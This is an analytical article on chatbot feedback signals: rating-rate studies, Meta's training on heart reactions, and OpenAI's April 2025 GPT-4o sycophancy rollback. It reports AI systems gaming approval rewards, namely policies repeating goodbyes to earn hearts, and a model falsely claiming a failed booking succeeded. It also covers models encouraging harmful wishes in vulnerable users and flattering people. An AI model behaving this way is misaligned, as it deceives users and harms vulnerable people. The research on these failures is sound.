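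Of the 78, 34 lacked basic knowledge that a better interface could supply, while 38 gave reasons that a more visible button would not remove. The 17 non-raters who were content also fit the idea that satisfaction makes people less likely to rate. These findings come from a small and unusual group, however. The survey ran in May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's launch, and the researchers deliberately looked for people who had given feedback. That is why 76% of respondents had used the thumbs buttons, so the figure can't be applied to ChatGPT users in general.

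More than half of those users who gave thumbs ratings also said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. The rates in the table's logs are all much lower. The users may have overestimated, but part of the difference could arise because they were counting sessions rather than answers. Someone who rated one answer in a session of twenty would count that session as a time they gave a rating.

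In a later study, *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people for half an hour each to learn what people do when an answer disappoints them. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included teachers and retired people, used chatbots mainly for simpler tasks, such as factual questions and clothing recommendations. The study covers feedback that users write in the chat, not rating buttons, but many of the same obstacles apply.

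Ten of the 16 participants complained that the assistant lost track of what they were trying to do. They usually began by repeating or rephrasing the request, often, as one admitted, "out of sheer laziness". Some split the task into smaller steps. When that failed, they started a new chat or tried a different model, and under time pressure many accepted a mediocre answer and fixed it themselves. One participant no longer attempted tasks that had previously taken seven prompts. The five less experienced users were especially likely to give up, and several of them had not known that they could give feedback.

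Sharma and colleagues explain these habits with the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as cooperative, with people trying to be relevant, truthful, clear and as informative as needed. They identify four barriers to good feedback, each caused partly by the model and partly by the user.

The common ground barrier arises when the assistant drifts from the goal. The user then restarts the chat and loses the context they had built up. The verifiability barrier arises when the assistant invents facts or sources and the user lets them through because they have no time to check. One participant relied on a quick look at the overall structure, "more of a gut check".

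The barrier of communication is that the assistant apologises without asking what the user meant, and the user can't put the problem into words. Several people said they could see something was wrong but found it hard to explain why. The barrier of informativeness is that the assistant does too little or too much, leaving out part of the task or making changes nobody asked for, and the user's reply, such as "try again", gives it too little detail to act on.

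Rating buttons avoid some of these problems. A thumbs-down requires no explanation, so users can report a fault they can't describe. But buttons don't help users verify answers. Users who haven't checked an answer can only rate how convincing it looks, and larger or better-placed buttons would collect more of these ratings without making the ratings any better informed.

### Twenty people and a redesigned chat window

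In a second study, Sharma and colleagues tested whether a different interface would improve feedback. They built FeedbackGPT, which resembles ChatGPT and runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o but has extra tools. Users can highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a step, or compare two versions side by side. If they are unsure what they want, they can open a panel of short questions from the model. The interface also suggests improvements to a message before the user sends it, and can explain how the model interpreted an instruction.

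Twenty people each completed two writing tasks, one with ChatGPT and one with FeedbackGPT, in random order. The tasks, such as writing a fellowship application, drew on personal experience, so the model could not do well without the participant's input. Participants used each system for at least 20 minutes. The researchers then coded every message that evaluated, corrected or guided an earlier answer.

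| Participants' feedback messages | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% | Yes |
| Say specifically what to change | 66% | 91% | Yes |
| Are clearly expressed | 78% | 85% | No |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 | Yes |

The second row is the most impressive. Judging by the interviews, this seems to be because participants could point at a sentence instead of describing where it was. They didn't express themselves much more clearly, though they thought they did, and they kept sending messages such as "Need one more version".

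Participants did not notice a benefit from the extra effort. They rated their own productivity almost the same with FeedbackGPT (3.65 out of 5) as with ChatGPT (3.63), and their ratings of the finished text were also close (3.91 and 3.87). Nine of the 20 felt that they still bore the burden of giving the right feedback. The coders also found unverifiable content in about half of the answers from both systems, so the tools made it easier to respond to such answers but did not make them less common.

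Some of the increase in length may come from FeedbackGPT adding each highlighted passage to the user's message along with the comment. *Feedback by Design* presents the tools as encouraging more frequent feedback, but it measured characters per message, not how often people chose to give feedback. The participants were volunteers, mostly from large technology companies and universities, and the task required them to work with the model for a fixed time, so the experiment doesn't show whether a tired user at home would open a comment panel. It gives good evidence that an interface can make feedback more specific once people have decided to give it, but much less evidence that an interface can persuade them to start.

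### Who pays and who benefits

Rating an answer takes a moment of attention, even with a perfect button, and the user gets almost nothing in return. The rating doesn't change the answer they already have. It may be used to train a model that appears months later, but as one of perhaps a million ratings, it will change very little. Any improvement benefits everyone who uses that model, including people who never rated anything. Economists call something like this a public good, and they generally predict that people will supply too little of it.

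Sharma and colleagues draw a similar account from organisational psychology, in which people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefits to outweigh the mental effort, time and social drawbacks. On this view, low rating rates are to be expected, and the remaining question is why anyone rates answers at all.

The incentives also help explain why developers at Google reacted in words much more often than with thumbs. About 8% of their turns showed feelings, more than 13 times the rate of button ratings. A developer who writes that the code still fails may get working code in the next answer, while clicking thumbs-down interrupts their work and brings no immediate benefit. Nam and colleagues suggest that negative messages outnumber positive ones for the same reason, since users often need to correct an answer to get a better one but don't need to praise it.

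Recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, give users more reason to rate than chatbots do. Someone who gives a film five stars can expect better suggestions, and the rating also helps other users. Sharma and colleagues cite research by Xiao and colleagues showing that, even with a music streaming service's voice assistant, interface choices strongly affected when and how users were willing to correct it. A chatbot could offer a similar benefit by visibly adapting to a person's ratings, but it would then learn what that person likes, which may not be what others need.

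Some users give feedback because they want to help others. In the ChatGPT survey, 152 people had gone beyond thumbs ratings and written comments through the feedback form. Their main motive was to contribute to AI development, well ahead of reporting a bug or asking for a feature. Only 17 of them had received any follow-up from OpenAI, and nearly half neither agreed nor disagreed that the company had addressed what they wrote. A developer that relies on these volunteers will hear mostly from people who care about AI, whose tastes may not be typical. Of everyone surveyed, 41% had done more than try out AI, machine learning or data science tools before they used ChatGPT.

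### Better buttons or better sampling

Better design could probably reduce the shortage of ratings. The measured rates differ by a factor of about 70 between hearts at Meta AI and thumbs among BlenderBot's first users. Some of that difference must come from design, because Meta AI users can reach the heart only through a long press. In the Alexa Prize, asking users directly produced scores for a large minority of conversations. In the ChatGPT survey, 34 of the 78 non-raters either did not know about the rating feature or did not know how to use it.

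Cider Chat, by contrast, had regular users and put the buttons beside every answer, yet its rate was still 0.6%. In the ChatGPT survey, 95% of those who had given feedback found it easy, so difficulty is unlikely to be what stops most people. The evidence suggests that design can multiply a very low rate several times, but that unprompted ratings will remain a small, self-selected fraction as long as raters gain nothing from them.

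Asking everyone for a rating could get around this, but frequent requests for explicit feedback can reduce satisfaction, according to a 2018 field experiment by Zhao and colleagues that Chang and colleagues cite. A chatbot that asked after every answer would therefore risk lowering the satisfaction it was trying to measure. It would probably also teach people to dismiss the question without reading it.

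A developer could instead ask users to rate a small random sample of answers. Suppose a product asks about 1% of its answers and 40% of those users respond. This gives ratings for 0.4% of answers, fewer than the thumbs in Cider Chat, but they are more informative because the developer chooses which answers to ask about. If 10% of the responses are negative, the true failure rate among the sampled answers is between 4% (if every silent user was satisfied) and 64% (if none was). That range is wide, but much narrower than the 0.2% to 99.6% that the same calculation gives for the 65 voluntary thumbs in the earlier example. Each user would see the question on about one answer in a hundred, which should also limit the annoyance.

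Random questions would still leave too little data on rare topics, and they don't help someone who can't tell whether the answer is right. Haddad and colleagues used clicks on links to the cited papers instead of ratings, because in Asta these clicks were better than thumbs at predicting whether a user would return. Their main measure of success was the click-through rate, the share of reports with at least one such click. Users click because they want the paper, so they need no extra incentive. But a click can mean either that the report led someone to exactly the right source or that they didn't trust its summary and went to check.

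## Meta AI: training on heart reactions

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, put a heart on only about one answer in a thousand, but the service is large enough to provide enough hearts for a training set. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han and colleagues trained a reward model on the hearts, used it to train chat models, and tested those models on live users.

### Why hearts and not thumbs

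The team wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. To check the last point, they compared people's first-day feedback with retention, defined as being active 8 to 14 days later. Their logistic regression controlled for several other factors, including how many prompts each person sent on the first day and how often they generated images.

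Hearts had the strongest positive association with retention. A rise of 10 percentage points in the heart ratio (presumably the share of answers with a heart) went with 8% higher odds of retention, an odds ratio of 1.08. The odds ratio was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. If 30% of new users return, raising the odds by 8% would increase that share to 31.6%. A 10-point rise is also very large, since it means one more heart for every ten answers, and the average is one per thousand.

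These are correlations. Someone who opens the app for company may give hearts and return the next week without the hearted answers causing the return. Controlling for how much people used the app on the first day doesn't remove differences in why they came. The gap between 1.08 and 1.05 is also small, and thumbs-down predicted departure almost as strongly as hearts predicted return, so the regression alone gives little reason to ignore thumbs. Han and colleagues also preferred hearts because people tended to give them to encouraging, positive answers, and that tendency turned out to matter a great deal.

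### One million examples

The reward model, called P[Love], estimates the probability that an answer will receive a heart. The team started from Llama3-8B, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it with binary cross-entropy, the loss used when each answer is marked on its own.

In an ordinary sample of a million answers, only about 1,000 would have hearts, and a model could get a low loss by always predicting that the chance of a heart was almost zero. Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of answers with hearts to 10%, which gave them 100,000 with hearts and 900,000 without. If none of those 100,000 answers was repeated, they came from roughly 100 million answers.

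The team also tested whether a reward model could learn to rank answers from labels on individual answers. They took a public dataset of helpfulness comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, kept one answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these answers was only 3% less accurate at picking preferred answers than a Bradley-Terry model trained on full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. But because the labels came from comparisons, the test left out the moods and circumstances that affect users' heart reactions.

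### What resampling does to the scores

Raising the share of hearts changes the meaning of the model's output. In live use the odds of a heart are 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.001. In the training set they are 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.111, which is 111 times as high. A model that fits the training set well inflates the odds for every answer by the same factor. If s is the model's output and p the true probability of a heart, then:

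s / (1 − s) = 111 × p / (1 − p)

p = s / (s + 111 × (1 − s))

| Output of the reward model | True probability of a heart |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.018% |
| 0.10 | 0.10% |
| 0.50 | 0.89% |
| 0.90 | 7.5% |

An output of 0.5 corresponds to a less than one in a hundred chance of a heart, though it looks like an even chance. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) gives an equivalent correction, which Dal Pozzolo and colleagues derived from Bayes' rule in 2015, and states that the correction is exact only if the underlying model is exact.

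Rankings stay the same because a higher s always means a higher p. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found a similar pattern in five datasets unrelated to chat. Discarding examples of the common class until both classes were equal in size raised the average gap between predicted and observed rates from 0.052 to 0.186. The chance that the classifier ranked a random positive example above a random negative one fell only from 0.850 to 0.839. Some of the decline in performance came from having too few examples left, which was not a problem for Meta.

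Averages are less reliable than rankings because correcting the outputs can change which policy has the higher average. Suppose every answer from policy X gets an output of 0.5, while half of policy Y's answers get 0.9 and half get 0.05. X has the higher average output, 0.5 against 0.475, but after correction X can expect hearts on only 0.9% of its answers and Y on 3.8%. Han and colleagues compared chat models by their average outputs, which were between 0.022 and 0.029 for the policies they trained. These averages are almost certainly uncorrected, since they would otherwise imply that users put hearts on 2 to 3% of answers. When most outputs are this low, the distortion is nearly proportional and the averages will usually be in the right order, but a few very high outputs could change that order.

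### Predicting the heart rates of new models

On 5,000 conversations from after the training period, the reward model ranked a random answer with a heart above a random answer without one 85% of the time. Its scores correlated only weakly with answer length (0.10), so it was not simply rewarding long answers.

The 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because the two answers usually come from different conversations. A model could do well by recognising affectionate chats and scoring every answer in them highly. Those scores would be useless for training a policy, which requires comparing answers to the same prompt. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's character chatbots, describes this shortcut. The ratio of positive to negative feedback differed so much between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation that reward models could score the type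 of use instead of the answer.

To avoid this problem, Han and colleagues ran a second test in which ten earlier chat models answered the same 10,000 prompts. They averaged the reward model's scores for each chat model and compared the averages with the change in the rate of heart reactions when Meta had tried each model on live users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the correlation is strong even at the low end. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that would lower the rate of heart reactions, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. They found similarly high correlations for several other signals, but warn that retention is much harder to predict from an answer.

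However, none of the ten models had been trained to earn hearts. Training on the score would push a model towards answers that the reward model wrongly rates highly, but these models' scores differed only because of other changes.

### Three policies on live users

The team next trained three policies from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. For each prompt, the policy generated four answers and learned from the one with the highest score, subject to a KL penalty. Reward models trained on annotators' judgements scored helpfulness and safety, and P[Love] scored how likely an answer was to get a heart. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 for all three policies, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

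Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three policies and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Live heart rate, change from baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
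| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive policy earned about 1,280 hearts per million answers, up from 1,000. Assuming exactly a million prompts per policy, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 19% to 37% for the aggressive policy and 1% to 19% for the moderate one. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but many prompts came from the same users, and some users give hearts far more readily than others. If this clustering raised the variance by just 17%, the moderate result would no longer be statistically significant, while the aggressive result would remain significant even after an eightfold increase.

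Even the larger gain, from 0.1% to 0.128%, is only 0.028 percentage points. If the association with retention were entirely causal, that gain would raise the odds that a user returns by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues report no retention figures for the live test.

The paper reports that helpfulness scores fell by 4% under the moderate policy and 16% under the aggressive one, but these percentages mean little because only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter. Adding 10 to every score would shrink the 16% drop to about 2%. The aggressive policy's average score is 0.25 points below the baseline's. For two answers that far apart, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring one 56% of the time. For the moderate policy's gap of 0.07 points, the figure is 52%. By this measure the loss is modest, though the scores come from a reward model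 rather than from people.

### Learning to say goodbye

The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, while their length stayed within 2% of the baseline. Both policies trained on hearts also began to end conversations, saying "bye" more often and asking about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

People often tap the heart as they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. Goodbyes tend to appear when satisfied users react, though they don't cause the satisfaction. The reward model therefore gave farewells high scores, and the policy produced more of them. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive policy wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, turn after turn.

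Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only in the aggressive policy, because only that policy repeated its goodbyes. This seems generous to the moderate policy, which said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline. In one of their examples, the moderate policy answers a user's hello by saying it was nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day.

The word "bye" probably accounts for little of the 28% gain. If the extra goodbyes earned hearts at the usual double rate, they would add only about 2%. Shorter conversations could matter much more, because the test counted hearts per answer. If one conversation in a hundred ends with a heart and the average conversation has ten answers, the heart rate is 0.1%. If the policy ends conversations after eight answers, the rate rises to 0.125%, a 25% gain with no extra hearts. Han and colleagues don't report the length of conversations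 or the number of hearts per user, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from shorter conversations.

Nie and colleagues found that approval also clustered at the end among users of Meta's character chatbots, this time as thumbs-up, and compared this with the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. They also noticed that users often left a clarifying question unrated and gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. Reward models trained on these ratings therefore favoured long answers over questions, even when the question had made the good answer possible.

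### Refusals and facts

Few people put a heart on a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples from the training data with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped. They left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the safety reward to counteract the problem. Violations on the safety test still rose by more than a percentage point in both policies trained on hearts.

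The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Users gave hearts to factual answers only when they seemed correct to them. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

But changing the tone can affect accuracy. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers trained models on answers rewritten in a caring, informal style, under instructions to preserve every factual detail. The models became less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Meta's published tests don't separately measure factual accuracy, so they don't show whether the more cheerful policies made more mistakes.

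### Whose hearts count

Heart reactions cluster in a few kinds of conversation, including emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing. After training, the rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

A small share of chats can dominate such a signal. Suppose 5% of answers are in companionship chats and 1% of those get hearts, while only 0.05% of all other answers do. The overall rate is then about 0.1%, as at Meta AI, but just over half of all hearts come from companionship chats. Han and colleagues present their method as a way to follow users' priorities instead of annotators' instructions, but it mainly follows the priorities of people who express affection to a chatbot. Their preferences then shape the tone of everyone else's answers.

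Emotional conversations also carry particular risks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model with repeated rounds of KTO on approval from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some of these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and approved of answers that encouraged harmful wishes, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage those wishes, while it behaved properly with everyone else. The researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble and used language models to play the users, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. But it means that a high average rate of heart reactions, even with an acceptable average safety score, can't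 rule out harm to a small group.

### Rewarding hearts only when the answer helps

Han and colleagues propose that future training reward hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high. In their experiment, the three objectives were separate tasks, each with its own prompts. On the prompts for hearts, the policy learned from whichever of its four answers had the highest P[Love] score. A pointless goodbye could therefore be chosen without being scored for helpfulness.

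With the proposed condition, both models would score the same answers. Suppose a user types something unintelligible. One answer is a warm goodbye, with a heart score of 0.12 and a helpfulness score of −0.5. Another is a question about what the user meant, with a heart score of 0.04 and a helpfulness score of 1.4. Ranking by hearts alone selects the goodbye. If answers must first have a helpfulness score of at least 1, only the question qualifies. When a user is really leaving, a goodbye should meet that minimum and could still be selected.

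The threshold would be difficult to set because helpfulness scores are not comparable between prompts. Nie and colleagues found that their preference model gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations, so a fixed threshold would exclude too many answers in long conversations and too few in short ones. Requiring each answer to score at least as well as the baseline policy's answer to the same prompt would avoid this problem.

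Han and colleagues did not test their proposal, but a related method has worked in creative writing. In *RLMR* (2025), any answer that breaks a stated constraint is penalized in training, however well written it is. This produced better writing and better compliance than fixed weights, without reward hacking. But it is easier to check whether an answer obeys an instruction than whether it helped someone, and a helpfulness model that misses factual errors would let them through. The condition also does not change which users' hearts are in the data.

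Nie and colleagues were more cautious with Meta's character chatbots. They tried models that predicted hearts, thumbs and whether the user would continue the conversation, but judged all of them too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. One version of their chatbot also beat its predecessor in 70.7% of their reward model's comparisons, but a measure of how much people used it fell by 2.9% in the live test. They kept annotators' preferences as the main reward. Of the predictions, they used only those for thumbs-up and continued conversation, to help choose which generated answers to include in supervised fine-tuning.

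## ChatGPT: the thumbs signal in the April 2025 GPT-4o update

Unlike the team behind Meta's character chatbots, OpenAI included users' approval in the reward for reinforcement learning. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

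### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version praised users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

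OpenAI published two explanations of the update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also described thumbs ratings as a routine part of how it teaches its models, so the ratings may not have been new in this update, but used in a new way.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and is more careful about causes. OpenAI states as fact that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes to memory and fresher data. It calls the rest of its explanation an "early assessment". Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs signal probably amplified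 the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Semafor wrote that the problem seemed to stem from the thumbs buttons, a stronger claim than OpenAI made. Neither of OpenAI's posts compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so how much that reward contributed to the problem is unknown.

### How a small reward can change the winner

During training, GPT-4o wrote answers to a prompt, and OpenAI rated them with several reward signals and made the higher-rated answers more likely. OpenAI hasn't explained how it combined the signals. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

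total = main reward + w × thumbs reward

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan. An honest answer points out that the costs don't add up, and scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on thumbs. A flattering answer calls the plan brilliant, and scores 0.6 on the main reward and 0.7 on thumbs. The honest answer leads by 0.2 on the main reward and trails by 0.4 on thumbs, so it has the higher combined score as long as the thumbs weight w is below 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

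If training includes the usual KL penalty, flattery becomes more common well before that point. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(total/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The last column of the table assumes that these are the only two possible answers, that the starting model gives them equally often, and that β is 0.1.

| Thumbs weight w | Honest total | Flattering total | Share of flattering answers after training |
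|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 69% |

When the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.3, the honest answer still has the higher total score, but the flattering answer is more than twice as common as it would be without that signal.

The thumbs weight needed for flattery to win also differs between prompts. On a question with a checkable answer, the main reward might score the honest reply 0.6 higher, and thumbs would need a weight of 1.5 to overturn that lead. On a personal dilemma, the lead might be only 0.04, and a weight of 0.1 would be enough. Flattery would then appear first in conversations about people's lives and plans, and maths or coding tests wouldn't detect it.

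Several changes can also combine to put the flattering answer ahead when none of them would do so alone. With a thumbs weight of 0.3, the honest answer leads by 0.08. Suppose another change shifts the comparison by 0.1 in favour of flattery. Alone, that change leaves the honest answer 0.1 ahead, but with both changes the flattering answer leads by 0.02. This matters because OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately before combining them into one model. It also evaluates the combined model, but this time the evaluations missed the problem.

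All these numbers are invented. OpenAI published no weights, so outsiders can't tell whether thumbs were a small addition or a large one.

### Approval now and benefit later

A user who asks ChatGPT whether tomorrow's presentation is ready may be glad to hear yes and give the answer a thumbs-up. If the presentation goes badly, nobody asks the user to rate the answer again. Paid annotators make mistakes too, but they aren't looking for reassurance about their own work. After the GPT-4o episode, the AI newsletter Interconnects suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer.

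Experiments support the idea that people rate flattery well even when it serves them badly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real past conflict with a chatbot for eight rounds, randomly assigning them to a version that affirmed their actions or one that did not. People rated the affirming version's answers 9% higher in quality. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. A thumbs rating would have captured only the difference in quality. The study measured what people said they would do to repair the relationship, not what they did, and an apology isn't always the right outcome.

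Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied continued use rather than a single conversation in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants talked about personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or were in a control group with no chatbot. After each session, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated it more helpful than users of the neutral chatbot rated theirs. Yet they were less satisfied with their social interactions in real life (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, the measure was exploratory, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Still, the chatbot with the higher session ratings had the worse later outcome, and a reward based on thumbs ratings would wrongly favor it.

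More flattery doesn't always earn better ratings, however. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used system prompts to give OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four personas: a baseline with no special instructions, an objective persona that put accuracy before agreement, and two that were mildly and strongly sycophantic. In a test where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective persona was still right 81.9% of the time at the end, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic persona 8.7%.

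The researchers then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as the four-day week, with one of the personas. People rated the objective persona lower than the baseline on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails using a persona's feedback, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between personas.

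Participants may have rated the objective persona lower for its manner rather than its disagreement, since the prompts changed both. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks, so they did not show that people prefer wrong answers.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) may explain why the extra flattery gained nothing. It found that people associated one part of sycophancy, excitement, with positive qualities in a chatbot, but not another part, obsequiousness. If users dislike grovelling, it is a little puzzling that a thumbs reward could help push GPT-4o so far towards it. Perhaps a model trained to predict thumbs learns to score agreeable text highly, and keeps raising the score as the text becomes more agreeable than people like. The policy would then keep adding flattery to raise its score, as Meta's did with goodbyes. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it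 trained such a predictor.

### What a model can learn from these ratings

Months before the update, Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a developer optimises a model for users' approval. Besides the therapy-like chats, their 2024 experiments covered booking a ticket, deciding whether to try something harmful such as smoking, and asking about politics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model, generated 128,000 different openings for conversations with simulated users, across 28 kinds of situation.

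The booking task is the clearest example of how a rating can fail to match the result. The booking tool always failed, but the simulated user couldn't see this and tended to react badly when told of an error, so the model learned to claim that it had booked the ticket. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the trained model stopped lying but began to talk people out of their trips, for instance by questioning the weather at the destination.

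Other precautions also worked poorly. In the therapy-like chats, harmful behaviour persisted even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. Standard sycophancy benchmarks often showed no change after training, and adding safety data sometimes improved the scores without fixing the behaviour. The models were small by today's standards, and the researchers expected harmful behaviour in these settings.

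Williams and colleagues also point out that real users can rate in bad faith, to steer a model towards harmful behaviour on purpose.

### Why the A/B tests looked good

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users of the old one. The results seemed to show that people liked it, and they probably did. An A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings can reveal when training has raised the reward model's predicted score without pleasing users. But an update that pleases users and serves them badly will still do well in the test, because their approval raises both the reward in training and the number of thumbs-up ratings.

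OpenAI's tests also counted side-by-side choices and usage, but flattery can raise those as well. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more willing to return to the affirming chatbot. Meta's researchers used retention to justify hearts, but these findings make it weaker evidence of lasting benefit. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also warns that A/B tests usually optimise for keeping users.

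A useful check must measure something flattery does not raise. A developer could ask the same people a month later whether they followed the advice and how it turned out, or have experts read a sample of answers.

OpenAI's internal expert testers spend time with every new model, and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy, and the other evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI trusted those results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

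### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In the first post, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. In the second, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block releases over behaviour or personality problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early.

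OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052. In early tests with live traffic, the GPT-5 model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users than GPT-4o did.

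In the business-plan example, a thumbs weight of 0.7 puts the flattering answer 0.08 ahead, so a flattery penalty above 0.08 would put the honest answer first. But the penalty applies only to flattery that the scoring system recognises. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, describes less blatant sycophancy as a large improvement but raises the concern that training against it will eventually produce flattery that people don't notice. OpenAI's results can't settle this, because it used a sycophancy score for training and then reported success on sycophancy measures.

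OpenAI also had commercial reasons to keep its chatbot warm. Soon after releasing GPT-5, it added phrases such as "Good question" and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* noted that the company didn't explain how such praise differs from sycophancy.

The promise about long-term satisfaction is harder to check. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but gave no method or weights. It also wrote that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI continued to learn from users through GPT-5's router, which chooses the model that answers each request. It trained the router continuously on signals such as users' preferences and their switches between models.

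In May 2025, OpenAI had not yet made tests of emotional reliance part of its release process. That autumn, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* included them among its new evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August 2026 update, still includes them but has no separate section on sycophancy. The accompanying announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), describes a model tuned to offer a correction when agreement would not be useful.

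OpenAI's tests of that release also conflicted. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable answers fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1%. OpenAI saw no such decline in its online experiments, so it released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. The online experiments are better evidence than the A/B tests of 2025, because OpenAI used them to look for undesirable answers instead of just counting thumbs. But the company again released a model despite a warning sign in one of its checks.

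The underlying tendency remains. When Naveed and Fain told GPT-5.4-mini, with no persona assigned, that they really liked a piece of work, its feedback became more positive in 94.7% of non-tied comparisons. ChatGPT adds its own instructions and uses other models, so its users may see less of this.

### Why keep the thumbs at all

OpenAI still defends the signal, saying that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". BlenderBot's ratings support this, since independent judges were much less likely to call a disliked message good. Thumbs-down ratings also come from real tasks, and they include failures that no annotator would think to test for.

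Thumbs-down ratings are also biased towards agreement. Users can give a thumbs-down to a correction they don't welcome, as the low ratings for Naveed and Fain's objective persona suggest, and a model that learns to avoid every thumbs-down may learn to avoid corrections. The remedy is to let users flag possible failures and have someone else judge them.

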